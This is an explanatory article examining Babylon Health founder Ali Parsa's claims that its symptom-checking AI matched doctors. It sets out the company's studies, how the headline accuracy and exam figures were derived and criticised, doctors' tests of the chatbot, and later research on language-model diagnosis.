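# Ali Parsa's claims that AI can match or replace doctors

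## Who Ali Parsa is and what he said AI would do

Ali Parsa is a British-Iranian entrepreneur who founded Babylon Health in 2013 and ran it until it went bankrupt in 2023. The London company sold medical consultations by smartphone and built software to assess patients' symptoms. While running it, Parsa told reporters, conference audiences and an audience of doctors that artificial intelligence could diagnose illness as well as a physician, or soon would, and that it would make healthcare accessible to everyone on earth.

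Parsa was born in Iran in 1965 and left in 1981, after the revolution. He studied engineering at University College London, where he received a PhD in engineering physics in 1995. Many press reports call him "Dr" because of that degree, but he is not a physician. He worked in investment banking at Credit Suisse, Merrill Lynch and Goldman Sachs. In 2004 he co-founded Circle, a company that ran private hospitals and in 2011 won the contract to manage Hinchingbrooke, a National Health Service (NHS) hospital. He stepped down as chief executive in 2012. Digital Health (2016) noted in an interview with him that this was before the Care Quality Commission (CQC), which inspects healthcare providers in England, rated Hinchingbrooke "inadequate" and Circle pulled out. He said in the same interview that running hospitals had taught him that 95% of people's healthcare needs "have nothing to do with hospitals".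 Since Babylon's collapse he has founded Quadrivia, which The Healthtech Podcast describes as an AI health assistant.

### What Babylon sold

Babylon opened to the public in April 2014 and at first sold access to human doctors. For £4.99 a month, a subscriber could talk to a GP (general practitioner, the British term for a family doctor) by phone or video as often as they liked. Digital Health reported that the company employed about 100 GPs by the spring of 2016. The GPs could send a prescription to the patient's pharmacy or, for another £49, refer the patient to a specialist. Insurers such as Bupa bought the service, and so did some 70 employers.

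Babylon introduced its AI in June 2016 as a free symptom checker, software that asks about symptoms and suggests possible causes, where to seek care, or both. The first version did only triage, which means deciding how urgently a patient needs care and whether they should go to an emergency department, see a GP or stay at home. Diagnosis requires the software to produce a differential diagnosis, the list of conditions that could explain the symptoms, and Babylon's later versions gave each condition a probability. Parsa's claims moved from triage to diagnosis between 2016 and 2018, but good results on one are not evidence about the other.

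In November 2017 Babylon added GP at Hand, an app-based practice that Londoners could switch to from their local surgery. The NHS paid it by capitation, a fixed sum per registered patient regardless of how much care the patient used. Patients could try the chatbot before they spoke to anyone, so the human doctor became "your last resort rather than your first", as MIT Technology Review put it in 2018.

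### Triage first, then diagnosis

Parsa made his most general argument in 2016, before the symptom checker was released. "Machines are able to recall every known disease perfectly," he told MIT Technology Review, and unlike human doctors "they don't have confirmation bias", the habit of favouring evidence that fits one's first guess. There are about 10,000 known diseases, and no doctor can remember them all. Clare Aitchison, a doctor in Norwich, agreed with him about recall but thought the difficulty was that patients describe the same symptom in very different ways. A doctor who knows the patient can allow for that, she said. She also expected the software to be either too sensitive, sending more people to the doctor, or not sensitive enough, missing serious illness. Parsa replied that a large number of doctors would be "rigorously testing our symptom checker". Regulations at the time did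 not allow the app to make formal diagnoses, so it could only recommend a next step.

That spring he made a stronger claim about triage. "We think it's actually more accurate than humans," he said in Smithsonian Magazine's *Could This App Replace Your Doctor?*, arguing that no human mind could compare hundreds of millions of combinations of symptoms. In the same interview he said "There will still be doctors", with machines taking "the basic, simple stuff". The next version would diagnose, but it would show its diagnosis to the doctor, not the patient.

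Babylon launched the triage tool on 7 June 2016 with a small contest at its offices, in which a professor of primary care played the patient (Digital Health, *Babylon Health launches new AI triage tool*, 2016). The software advised seeing a GP within a few hours for an imaginary sore ear, while a senior nurse advised going to a pharmacist. The software also advised seeing a GP within hours for a sore arm, but a doctor, Keziah Austin, thought two weeks would be soon enough. Parsa said that the software's and the clinicians' answers were all safe, and that medicine is not mathematics but "a judgement call".

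Talking to the reporter afterwards, he was less modest. He said that in an earlier test on 102 clinical scenarios, a panel of GPs had judged the software's triage correct 90.2% of the time, against 77.5% for junior doctors and 73.5% for nurses. "It is superior," he said. The two remarks are hard to reconcile. If triage is a judgement call, the 90.2% score measures how often the software agreed with one panel's judgement, which is useful to know but doesn't quite show that the software is superior. Austin did not think it was superior either. She found that it "errs slightly on the side of caution".

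In January 2017 the NHS announced that it would try the triage chatbot in north London as an alternative to ringing 111, its non-emergency line. At about that time, the Financial Times reported that Parsa meant to create "a superhuman doctor". Telecare Aware's *Babylon as AI diagnostician* repeats the newspaper's phrase, but the wording may be the journalist's rather than Parsa's. When EU-Startups asked him early that year whether he was replacing doctors, he answered "No." He said the technology worked alongside them, but also that it processed symptoms "much faster and more accurately than the human brain".

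By March, Parsa expected Babylon's software soon to diagnose "more accurately and faster than a doctor in most cases", he told the Telegraph, in a report that Medical Brief carried. TimesLIVE's *UK patients urged to consult robots rather than doctors* (2017) ran the same report, but its opening line made a much stronger claim, with "almost any doctor" in place of "a doctor in most cases". Parsa's reason was that Babylon had collected "300 million pieces of knowledge". He also drew a comparison with chess, where he said no person can beat the machine but the best games come when a machine assists the players. Research on whether the software could outdo doctors at full diagnosis was still to come, though the company said trials had already shown that it could for abdominal diseases.

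His timetable varied. In November, when GP at Hand opened, he called Babylon "the beginning of the end for the old-fashioned way we use healthcare" and predicted in The Times that computers would be better than doctors at diagnosis within a few years. But in TechRadar's *Creating the Google of medicine*, an undated interview probably also from 2017, he was asked how far off a phone was that could diagnose anyone on earth, and he answered "We're there." He said Babylon had "solved the problem scientifically" and, after rigorous testing, would release a product within months that could diagnose 80% of primary care diseases.

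As evidence, Parsa cited an episode of the BBC science series Horizon in which, he said, "the machine was diagnosing as well as a doctor". When TechRadar checked, it found that a GP in the programme had pretended to have fibroids and typed the symptoms into the chatbot, which named the condition. TechRadar found this impressive but "not exactly" what Parsa seemed to be claiming. When it asked Babylon, a spokesperson called the technology "a work in progress".

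In February 2018 he went further and argued that doctors ought to use AI, telling Science Business that diagnosing disease without it would soon look "ignorant, negligent and maybe even criminal". A Babylon employee later used the quote to open *The internal-external AI gap*, an essay from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard.

### The evening at the Royal College of Physicians

The best-known version of the claim dates from 27 June 2018, when Babylon presented its software to an auditorium of doctors at the Royal College of Physicians in London and streamed the event live. Babylon said the software had passed the MRCGP, the exam British trainee GPs must pass to qualify. A different college, the Royal College of General Practitioners (RCGP), sets that exam.

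Accounts differ on who announced the result. Parmy Olson, who covered the evening for Forbes, reports that Mobasher Butt, a doctor and Babylon director, gave the average pass mark over five years as 72%, asked how Babylon had done, and answered, "It got 82%." Jackson (2018), in *'High-performing' cyberdoc puts British GPs on defensive*, a report for the news agency AFP, credits Parsa with presenting the findings, but Olson's account is more detailed. The score in the company's press release, as given in Scientific Computing World's *Babylon AI achieves equivalent accuracy with human doctors*, is 81%, and most other reports use that figure.

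Parsa gave the demonstration on stage. A woman with dizzy spells answered the chatbot's questions while a table on the screen kept re-ranking her possible illnesses, until Ménière's disease, a disorder of the inner ear, came top at 80% probability. A human doctor then appeared by video and asked a few more questions while software tracked the patient's facial expressions for him. He agreed with the AI's diagnosis before prescribing a drug.

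Parsa said in the press release that the result showed anyone could have "free access to health advice that is on-par with top-rated practicing clinicians". Earlier in the release, the company claims parity with "practising clinicians"; Parsa added "top-rated". He told Digital Health's *Babylon Health says AI abilities 'on par with human doctors'* (2018) that the results were "phenomenal" and that it was incredible for a machine to pass "with flying colours in its first go". The attribution of another phrase, "a world first and a major step", is less certain. Stanford Medicine 25's *AI to Complement* prints it as a quotation from Parsa, but in Olson's article the words are her paraphrase.

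The RCGP objected at once. Its vice-chair, Martin Marshall, said that no app or algorithm could do what a GP does and that the college's real exam questions were not public. Babylon had instead used sample questions and revision material. Parsa replied, in BBC remarks quoted in *Can a bot take over primary care*, that he "would be delighted" if the college shared its papers so that he could replicate the exam exactly. Helen Stokes-Lampard, the college's chair, told BBC radio that what existed so far was "some in-house research from Ali and his team". Parsa told Paul Sandle of Reuters that the criticism "saddened" him because Babylon had never designed the app to replace doctors.

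Two interviews later that summer give conflicting accounts of how Babylon's software compared with doctors. In August, Parsa told McElroy, in *AI can be a coach for health says Babylon founder*, that Babylon had trained its system "to become the best doctor there can be" and that the next job was to make it the best psychologist. The article compares the software's 81% score with doctors being right 72% of the time, but 72% was the average pass mark, not the doctors' average score. It is unclear whether Parsa or the reporter made the mistake. In September, in The Drum's *Doctor's orders*, an interview about making Babylon "the Google of healthcare", he said he wanted "an AI doctor you can rely on" and that the primary care AI was then "80% as accurate as a human doctor". Taken literally, that is well short of the parity he had announced in June. He may have been misremembering the software's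 80% score on a separate set of invented cases.

### Did he say AI would replace doctors?

Parsa does not say outright in any of these statements that AI will replace doctors. He denied it from 2016 onwards, most plainly in the week of the June event, when he told the BBC that AI "is never going to replace a doctor, but just to help". He also said that an AI on its own "cannot look after a patient". The Sunday Times lists "the complete automation of healthcare" among the topics of a podcast with him, but that is the newspaper's summary.

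Parsa did say that AI could take over diagnosis. "Diagnosis does not need a doctor or empathy," he told TechRadar. He argued that it was a matter of probabilities, which machines handle better than brains do, and that a GP who no longer had to spend the appointment on it could ask how the patient was feeling. He was blunter with Olson: "You don't need to see a doctor for a diagnosis." Yet within days of the event he told MedCity News that the app gave patients health information and not a medical diagnosis. According to Medical Brief's *Software 'performs better than humans' in Royal College's GP exam*, the reason for this label was that regulators had not approved the technology. The caveat therefore concerned what Babylon could lawfully call its answers and was not a retraction of the claim about how good they were.

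### Four claims

Parsa's statements amount to four separate claims, and each could be true while the others are false.

1. Machines are in principle less prone to error than doctors. This is the 2016 argument from perfect recall and the absence of confirmation bias. It concerns what happens once the symptoms are in the machine, and Aitchison's objection was about how they get there.

2. AI will soon diagnose better than doctors. "Soon" in March 2017 had become "within a few years" by November. The forecast is about computers in general, so it could come true without Babylon.

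3. Babylon's system already matches doctors. He claimed this for triage in 2016, for diagnosis in the TechRadar interview and for "health advice" in June 2018. Of the four it is the easiest to check, because it concerns a particular product at a particular time.

4. AI will make care affordable worldwide. The world is short of five million doctors, Parsa argued, citing the World Health Organization, and about two thirds of the cost of healthcare is salaries, so care stays scarce and dear for as long as every patient has to see a doctor. He estimated for McElroy that of 3,000 first contacts with Babylon about 1,000 led to a video consultation and only 100 to a meeting in person. Here the promise to help doctors and not replace them is under most strain, since the saving comes from using less of their time. He qualified this claim too, agreeing that in most developed countries the best results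 would probably come from doctors and software together: "They can improve each other," Medical Brief quotes him as saying. The rest of the saving was to come from catching illness early. He told Olson that a $10 problem left alone becomes a $100 one; for TechRadar the £10 problem had grown to £1,000.

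## The tests behind the claim that AI matched doctors

Most of the accuracy figures that Parsa and Babylon quoted come from two experiments in which the company's software and human clinicians assessed the same invented patients. The first, in 2016, tested only triage, and the second, in 2018, also tested diagnosis. Parsa co-authored the paper on the first experiment but not the one on the second.

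### The 2016 triage study

*Sorting out symptoms* (Middleton, Butt and colleagues, 2016) describes Babylon's first symptom checker, which worked like a flow chart. The user picked a part of the body and answered multiple-choice questions. Certain answers, or combinations such as chest pain with shortness of breath, were "red flags", and the checker immediately advised the user to go to an emergency department. The other answers added or subtracted points, and the total helped determine whether the checker advised seeing a GP, seeing a pharmacist or staying at home.

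A medical expert employed by Babylon, who had not worked on the app, wrote 102 clinical vignettes (descriptions of invented patients) for the test. Three clinicians rated how urgently each patient needed care, and their majority view counted as the right answer. Actors played the patients in mock consultations with 12 doctors and 17 nurses, and entered the same symptoms into the app. The app chose the right level of care (self-care, GP or emergency) in 88.2% of cases and the nurses in 73.5%. The doctors' score is 75.5% in the paper's text but 77.5% in its table. The lower figure is probably a mistake, because the table's breakdown by urgency adds up to 79 right answers out of 102, or 77.5%.

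The 90.2% that Parsa quoted at the launch came from a separate run, in which a medical expert entered the symptoms instead of an actor. The doctors and nurses he compared the AI with got their information from actors, so the comparable figure is 88.2%, a difference of only two patients.

This was a good result for triage. The app sent every emergency case to hospital, whereas the doctors and the nurses each caught 82% of them. It took about a minute on average, compared with three for the doctors. Both the app and the doctors sent some people to hospital who didn't need to go. But a Babylon employee wrote the cases, the safety review was internal, and Babylon published the work as a technical report. The study also didn't test diagnosis, which Middleton and colleagues, Parsa among them, called "by far the most challenging task". They argued that showing patients a list of possible diseases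 could frighten them, and that advice on where to seek help was more useful.

### How the 2018 system worked

Two years later Babylon had a system that did list possible diseases. *A comparative study of artificial intelligence and human doctors* (Razzaki, Baker and colleagues, 2018) describes it as a probabilistic model, a network that links risk factors to diseases and diseases to symptoms. Each disease starts with a probability based on how common it is. Babylon took these probabilities from epidemiological data where it could, and medical experts estimated how often each disease produces each symptom.

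When a patient reports symptoms, the software uses Bayes' rule to rank possible diseases. In the simplest case, it multiplies how common each disease is by how likely that disease is to produce those symptoms, then compares the results. A common illness that fits the symptoms fairly well can therefore outrank a rare one that fits perfectly. The software then asks the question most useful for confirming or ruling out the top-ranked diseases.

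The software uses the same probabilities for triage. For each of six options, from calling an ambulance to self-care, it multiplies the probability of each disease by the harm the patient would suffer if they had that disease and followed that advice. It sums the results, adds a penalty for needless urgency, and recommends the option with the lowest total. Red-flag rules override the calculation when a patient has certain dangerous combinations of symptoms.

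Parsa told Digital Health that no one else in the world was training a machine in this way. Enrico Coiera, a professor of medical informatics, was less sure the method was new. In *Paper Review* (2018), a critique he put online two days after the launch event, he called the Bayesian approach "cool" but wondered whether it counted as AI.

### Seven GPs and 100 invented patients

Razzaki and colleagues ran their test in June 2018. Independent doctors wrote 100 vignettes, each based on a condition the software already covered. This excluded skin conditions, pregnancy and children. Babylon hired seven GPs to act as the doctors. Other GPs, some of them Babylon employees, played the patients, because the researchers cared more about getting the details of each case right than about having the patients sound like laypeople. The doctors each assessed between 47 and 78 cases, and the software assessed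 all 100.

The researchers scored diagnoses on recall and precision. Recall is the share of cases in which the right condition appeared anywhere in the differential diagnosis. Precision is the share of the listed conditions that were right, so a long list lowers it. Three doctors, one independent and two working for Babylon as GPs, also rated each list from "poor" to "excellent" without knowing which lists came from the software.

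| Measure | Babylon's software | Doctors' average |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 80.0% | 83.9% |
| Precision | 44.4% | 43.6% |
| Triage that was safe | 97.0% | 93.1% |
| Triage that was appropriate | 90.0% | 90.5% |
| Lists "okay" or better, independent judge | 83.0% | 90.4% |
| Lists "okay" or better, first Babylon GP | 52.0% | 84.0% |
| Lists "okay" or better, second Babylon GP | 53.0% | 71.1% |

Razzaki and colleagues called the software's accuracy "comparable" to the doctors' and concluded that such systems could offer accuracy and safety "approaching that of human doctors". Both are fair descriptions of the recall and precision results. Parsa's phrase "top-rated" has less support, since six of the seven doctors had higher recall than the software.

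All three raters preferred the doctors' lists on average. One of Babylon's own GPs judged 48% of the software's lists "poor", against 16% of the doctors'. Razzaki and colleagues suspected that the two Babylon GPs disliked long lists. After seeing these ratings, they retuned the software to give shorter lists. Its ratings then rose to about the doctors' level, though its recall fell.

Triage was again the better result for Babylon. Advice counted as safe if it was at least as urgent as the judge's minimum, so a program that sent everybody to hospital would score 100% for safety. The appropriateness score also counted needless urgency as an error. Judging by the gap between the two scores, the software was overcautious in 7% of cases and the doctors in about 2.6%. Three Babylon GPs repeated the judge's exercise. By their standards, the software was again safer than the average doctor, but by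 the standards of two of them its advice was less appropriate.

### Where the 81% and the 98% came from

The 81% exam score in Babylon's press release does not appear in the paper, which tested the software on two small sets of exam-style cases. The first set had 15 questions based on the RCGP's online self-test for the written part of the MRCGP. The software received all the information in each question and had the right condition among its top three suggestions in 13, or 86.7%. The second set had 36 cases from two published revision books for the clinical part, and the software had to ask for the details. It had the right condition in its top three in 27, or 75.0%. The 81% is probably the mean of those two percentages, 80.8%, rounded up. Counting all 51 cases equally gives 78.4%.

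Babylon compared its AI's score of 81% with 72%, the average pass mark for the whole MRCGP, which tests many skills besides diagnosis. Razzaki and colleagues warned that their result did not demonstrate "an ability to pass the examination in full", but Parsa was telling reporters that the machine had passed. Pulse's *Babylon claims its in-app clinical advice is ‘on par’ with GPs* and McElroy's later interview with Parsa both treated the 72% as the doctors' own score.

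Coiera also criticized the comparison because the software got credit for a right answer anywhere in its top three, while exam candidates presumably had to commit to one. Another test in the same paper, on 30 vignettes from a 2015 study of symptom checkers by Hannah Semigran and colleagues, suggests how much this matters. The software's first suggestion was right in 70.0% of cases, against 75.3% for three doctors. When the top three suggestions counted, the software scored 96.7% and the doctors 90.3%.

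The RCGP told Pulse that the revision questions did not necessarily represent the range or standard of the real exam, and its vice-chair, Martin Marshall, called the claim to have beaten the average candidate "dubious". Mobasher Butt, Babylon's medical director, replied in a statement quoted by MobiHealthNews that the questions followed the exam's format exactly and that the college itself had set the pass mark. He told AFP that the college was defending a "financially self-interested status quo". Butt did not address the difference between diagnostic questions and the whole exam in either reply.

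The press release, as Scientific Computing World printed it, gave 98% as the software's accuracy on the conditions seen most often in primary care, where doctors scored between 52% and 99%. Razzaki and colleagues got this figure by reweighting their existing results so that cases of common diseases counted for more than cases of rare ones, not by running a separate test on common illnesses. The reweighting raised the software's recall from 80.0% to 97.9%.

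Reweighting is reasonable in principle, because GPs see far more colds than rare diseases. With so few cases, though, one or two very common conditions can determine the score. Doctor A missed the right condition in 9 of 47 cases, one of them a very common disease. Reweighting lowered Doctor A's score from 80.9% to 52.0%, which is the 52% in the press release. Razzaki and colleagues warned that the reweighted results were "highly sensitive to a few vignettes", but the release left that warning out.

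### Doctor B

Coiera's most damaging point was that one of the seven doctors pulled down the group's average. Doctor B had a recall of 64.1%, when the next lowest was 80.9%, and saw more cases than any of the others. Without Doctor B, the remaining six average 87.3% for recall and 44.7% for precision, which puts the software behind on both, at 80.0% and 44.4%.

Excluding the worst performer after the test biases the comparison, and Babylon's chief scientist, Saurabh Johri, made a version of this argument. He said that all the doctors were registered and regularly saw real patients, and that even without Doctor B the software performed much like Doctors A and D. That is true, but Doctor A had the lowest recall of the remaining six and Doctor D tied for the next lowest. The software's lead in precision was less than one percentage point and depended on which seven doctors were tested. The triage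 result depends less on Doctor B, without whom the doctors' average for safety rises only to 93.7%.

Razzaki and colleagues ran no significance tests, so they could not say which differences might be due to chance. A score of 80 out of 100 has a margin of error of roughly eight points either way, so the software could have been as good as the average doctor or a good deal worse. Johri replied that the study was a pilot meant to give an "initial comparison".

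Coiera also doubted that the role play accurately reproduced a consultation. GPs who worked for Babylon might know how the software liked to receive information, and whoever typed in the symptoms had to translate them into terms it recognised. He objected that Babylon could exclude conditions its software did not cover, while the doctors were not allowed to skip the ones they were bad at. However, the design helped the doctors by having them pick their diagnoses from the software's own list of conditions, which always contained the right answer.

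### The Lancet letter and Babylon's reply

In *Safety of patient-facing digital symptom checkers*, a letter to The Lancet in November 2018, Fraser, Coiera and Wong praised Babylon for describing its system in some detail and thought it might improve on the average symptom checker. But they found no convincing evidence that it could outperform doctors "in any realistic situation", and wrote that it "might perform significantly worse". One of their reasons was that doctors, not lay users, had entered the data.

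Johri's reply appears in full in Digital Health News' *Review says Babylon’s AI claims lack ‘convincing evidence’* (2018). He said that Babylon's intention "was not to demonstrate or claim" that the system could do better than doctors "in natural settings". The comparison held only in a controlled role play, and he noted that the paper had called for larger studies with real patients.

Parsa had spoken quite differently in June, when he claimed that the AI matched "top-rated" clinicians. The two men do not strictly contradict each other, because Johri was denying a claim of superiority. But Parsa was talking about real people seeking advice, and his own scientists had written that their results "cannot be directly interpreted with respect to real-world accuracy and safety". They also noted that Babylon had not yet released the version they tested.

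In *Babylon's 'chatbot' claims were no more than clever PR*, Sam Finnikin, a GP and researcher at the University of Birmingham, complained that Babylon had presented a public relations campaign as a journal article, without peer review or a statement of conflicts of interest. The company's reply, printed beneath his complaint, repeated Parsa's phrase "top-rated" and promised a more extensive, peer-reviewed study later that year.

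### The peer-reviewed papers of 2020

In November 2020, Baker, Perov and colleagues published a peer-reviewed version, *A Comparison of Artificial Intelligence and Human Doctors*, which reported the same scores from the same June 2018 role play. They dropped the exam section and declared that most of them were current or former Babylon employees. They added a 95% confidence interval for the doctors' average recall, 75.6% to 92.3%, which includes the software's 80.0%.

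Babylon's other paper that year, by Jonathan Richens and colleagues in Nature Communications, is better evidence that software can beat doctors. More than 20 Babylon GPs wrote 1,671 cases covering over 350 illnesses, and 44 other Babylon GPs each diagnosed at least 50 of them. A new algorithm estimated whether a symptom would still be present if the patient did not have the disease, which helps to separate causes from associations. According to Babylon (2020), its diagnoses included the right disease in 77.26% of cases, against 71.40% for the average doctor and 72.52% for an older type of algorithm. It scored higher than 32 of the 44 doctors and lower than 11.

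This test was much larger, and the margins of error for the new algorithm and the average doctor do not quite overlap. It was also narrower, because the doctors and the software worked from written cases and did not have to question a patient. The algorithm was not in Babylon's app. Parsa was more careful this time, saying that the result "should not be sensationalised as machines replacing doctors".

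### How the 2017 forecast has fared

In 2017 Parsa predicted that computers would be better than doctors at diagnosis within a few years. Symptom checkers like Babylon's did not become better than doctors in that time. *The diagnostic and triage accuracy of digital and online symptom checker tools* (Wallace, Chan and colleagues, 2022) reviewed ten studies, one of which included Babylon. On average, the tools listed the correct diagnosis first in only 19% to 38% of cases, depending on the study.

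Parsa's forecast looks much more plausible in 2026 because of large language models, which learn from huge quantities of text. These systems differ from Babylon's, so their results cannot show that its software matched doctors in 2018.

The widest gap so far between AI and doctors comes from a Microsoft system called MAI-DxO, in which one language model acts as a panel of five doctors. One ranks the most likely diseases, another chooses tests and a third looks for flaws in the others' reasoning. The researchers gave it 304 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, and it had to ask for further findings step by step. It diagnosed about 83% correctly, compared with about 36% for doctors who could look things up, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026). The doctors were general physicians (Revell, *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors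 in complex diagnoses*, 2026), who don't see such cases on most days. Still, this is the kind of superiority Parsa predicted, although it came several years later than he said it would.

AI and doctors performed more similarly in a test on ordinary patients. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's AMIE at a primary care clinic in Boston. One hundred patients described their complaint to AMIE by text chat up to five days before an urgent care appointment. A doctor monitored the chats for safety and never had to stop one. Of the 98 patients who went on to their appointment, AMIE had listed the eventual diagnosis for 90% and put it first for 56%. Doctors rated the lists of possible diagnoses and the treatment plans from AMIE and the human clinicians without knowing which were whose. They found no significant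 difference in the quality of diagnosis, but rated the clinicians' treatment plans as more practical and cost-effective.

That is close to the parity Babylon announced in 2018, and this time the patients were real. But the clinicians received AMIE's chat and its list of diagnoses before they saw the patient, so their own diagnoses were not independent of it, which weakens the comparison. So does the lack of a confirming test in 52 of the 98 cases, where the final diagnosis often rested on the clinician's own judgement. The clinic had also screened out emergencies, and the study excluded mental health complaints and known pregnancies.

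*Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (2026) describes a test using 120 simulated video appointments. Primary care doctors equalled or beat Google's "AI co-clinician" on every measure. The doctors scored 84% for differential diagnosis and the AI scored 73%, although the margins of error overlap.

The result most relevant to Babylon's promise comes from *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), which tested how well people do when they use chatbots. The researchers gave 1,298 British adults medical scenarios and asked them what might be wrong and where to seek care. They randomly assigned people to use one of three chatbots or whatever method they would normally use at home. When given the full scenario directly, the chatbots named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same chatbots did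 so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, which was worse than the control group, and they were no better than that group at choosing where to seek care.

The models in that trial date from 2024, and newer ones may well do better. But much of the trouble came from the conversations between users and chatbots. In 16 of the 30 transcripts examined, the user's first message left out important information, and people often ignored correct suggestions. Clare Aitchison, the Norwich doctor, had warned of a similar problem in 2016. Bean and colleagues also repeated the experiment with a language model playing the patient, and the chatbots scored better than they had with real people. Babylon had GPs play the patients in its 2018 test, so that test could not have detected this problem.

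## What doctors, former staff and regulators saw in use

David Watkins, a cancer specialist at the Royal Marsden hospital in London, started testing Babylon's chatbot in 2017. He entered the symptoms of invented patients and posted screen recordings of the answers on Twitter as DrMurphy11. Watkins tested the app the public used, whereas Babylon's own studies had used actors and GPs in a role play. But he was a doctor, and he chose his cases. He told the trade magazine Pulse that he entered "red flag presentations and common issues" such as chest pain, breathlessness and colds (*Babylon launches ‘troll’ attack on doctor who tested AI app*).

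In one test the patient was a 67-year-old smoker with pain in the centre of his chest. The chatbot suggested gastritis, an inflammation of the stomach lining, or a sickle cell crisis, a complication of an inherited blood disorder, and told him to see a GP within six hours. A heart attack is far more likely in such a patient, as the cardiologist Amitava Banerjee confirmed on the BBC's Newsnight, according to Telecare Aware's *Babylon Health fires back at critic @DrMurphy11*. Watkins told MedCity News in 2020 that some of the basic faults he had reported in 2017 were "still evident today".

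In Babylon's 2016 test, the app had sent every emergency patient to hospital. Both results can be true, because that test covered 102 cases on an older version, and a fault that appears only with one combination of answers goes unnoticed until somebody enters it.

In September 2019 Watkins ran one case twice, changing only the patient's sex. The patient was a 59-year-old smoker with sudden chest pain and nausea. According to Undark's *Medical Advice From a Bot*, the chatbot suggested depression or a panic attack for the woman, while for the man it added serious heart problems and recommended going to an emergency department or calling an ambulance. In The Times's account, which Sharkey repeats in *A GP App Endorsed By The NHS Has Been Criticised*, the woman was 60 and was advised to contact her GP within six hours if the symptoms lasted.

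A matched pair is stronger evidence than a single case, because only the patient's sex could explain the difference. Some difference is defensible, since heart attacks are more common in men of that age and a program that works from probabilities should rank one lower for a woman. But Babylon's software was also supposed to weigh the harm that wrong advice would do, which means a woman with these symptoms should go to hospital even if a panic attack is more likely. Babylon replied politely on Twitter, then published a blog post that acknowledged bias in healthcare as a problem but defended the chatbot's performance.

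Other testers besides Watkins also found faults. In 2017 Hamish Fraser and David Wong, whose criticism of the 2018 study later appeared in The Lancet, helped Wired UK compare several symptom checkers. Babylon's did worst at identifying common illnesses, including asthma and shingles. Fraser told Undark that he had "no axe to grind" at that point and expected the company to disappear. The consumer group Which? tried Babylon, the rival app Ada and the NHS's 111 online service on two scenarios written by a GP. Which?'s *Can you trust AI symptom checkers* (2019) said that the NHS service tended towards caution, while the two apps sometimes missed potentially significant red flags. Babylon replied that its app gave triage advice and listed possible diagnoses only to explain that advice.

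### The "troll" statement

Tests like these can show that a fault exists but not how often patients run into it. Babylon stressed this limit in February 2020, when Watkins gave up his anonymity at a Royal Society of Medicine conference and then appeared on Newsnight. In a statement of more than 700 words, the company called him a "Twitter troll" who had posted over 6,000 "misleading attacks". It said he had run 2,400 tests and raised concerns about fewer than 100 results, MobiHealthNews reported in *Chatbot Babylon fires back at Twitter critic*. It also said a panel of clinicians had looked into those results and corrected 20 errors. Babylon did not confirm to MedCity News which errors these were.

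Twenty errors in 2,400 tests is a rate of 0.8%, but that figure is no better than Watkins's recordings as an estimate of how often the chatbot went wrong, because Watkins chose the cases and Babylon decided what counted as an error. The true rate could be lower for the general public, who mostly have minor complaints, and much higher for people with chest pain. The 20 corrections do show that some of the faults were real. Watkins says a journalist told him in 2018 that Babylon's medical director, Mobasher Butt, had dismissed the videos as edited to make the chatbot look bad.

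Babylon's other defence was that Watkins's tests were theoretical, whereas real people had used the chatbot millions of times without a single report of harm. It added that 85% of users gave it five stars, according to Telecare Aware's *Babylon Health exits last NHS hospital contract as a ‘distraction’*. Neither figure measures what happened to the patients. Someone who stays at home with a heart attack on a chatbot's advice may die, or may reach hospital and never tell the company. Users can also be satisfied with reassurance that turns out to be wrong. To learn whether the advice was safe, Babylon would have had to follow up a sample of users and compare what the chatbot told them with their eventual diagnoses.

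Keith Grimes, Babylon's clinical innovation director, told Undark in 2019 that the company had taken "important steps" to validate the technology, but "that hasn't been in the form of clinical trials yet". Babylon was then planning randomised trials with university researchers. An internal validation in the area where the NHS piloted the software had found its triage appropriate in every case, but IE University could find no further public details when it wrote a case study of the company.

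Babylon and Watkins also disagree about who refused to talk. Babylon's statement said Watkins had turned down repeated invitations to meet its doctors and test the AI, and challenged him to submit all his data to independent experts. Watkins told Pulse that he had asked for a meeting with Babylon and the regulators in May 2018, when he thought the faults had become critical, and that nobody acknowledged the request. He found the statement "mildly threatening". He objected less to the chatbot's flaws than to Babylon's promotion of it as safe and as good as a doctor, saying "you can't have it both ways". The statement came from the company, and Grimes, not Parsa, defended the chatbot on Newsnight, saying it gave out "safe information" that helped patients seek help at the right time.

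### What former staff described

Forbes interviewed current and former staff and outside doctors in December 2018. It reported broad concerns that Babylon had rushed out software without careful vetting and "then exaggerated its effectiveness", in a passage Undark quotes. Babylon objected strongly. Most staff who have spoken to reporters about the technology did so anonymously, which makes their accounts harder to check.

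Hugh Harvey, a radiologist, worked at Babylon for about a year from late 2016 and was its head of regulatory affairs for clinical AI. He told the technology news site Sifted (*The rise — and fall — of Babylon*, 2023) that when he arrived, the chatbot ran on an Excel spreadsheet of clinical pathways written by junior doctors. Babylon started building its probabilistic model in 2017, but doctors still entered the probabilities by hand. The only AI he recalled was some language processing at the start, which could work out from "I've got a headache" that the user was talking about their head.

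Much of this matches Babylon's own papers, which described first a flow chart and then a model that relied partly on experts' estimates. Whether such a system counts as AI depends partly on the definition. Babylon's chief scientist, Saurabh Johri, defended the approach to Undark, saying that staff could "look under the hood" and follow the software's reasoning, which is difficult with systems that learn their own patterns from data. Babylon did use deep learning, which works that way, to interpret messages and speed up the search for matching diseases.

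Harvey's evidence is more relevant to how Babylon sold the software. He told MedCity News that when he applied for the job, the company was offering the public "an AI-driven triaging system", and that he learned at his job interview that the AI was unfinished. He also heard of sales staff promising customers functions that nobody had built or planned, though he wasn't present at the negotiations. The article, *Babylon Health’s CEO ‘Should Spend Some Time With Elizabeth Holmes’*, takes its title from a remark by Watkins comparing Parsa with the convicted founder of the blood-testing company Theranos. Harvey said many good people worked at Babylon, and he blamed its leadership for overselling. He left in late 2017, so he has no first-hand knowledge of the system that Babylon tested in 2018. Neither Parsa nor the company responded to MedCity News.

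A former employee who wrote to Watkins anonymously called the chatbot "not AI at all". The employee said that most of the model's data came from local doctors' subjective estimates, and that these varied too widely to support reliable statistics. If true, that is a serious weakness, because the software uses those numbers to rank diseases.

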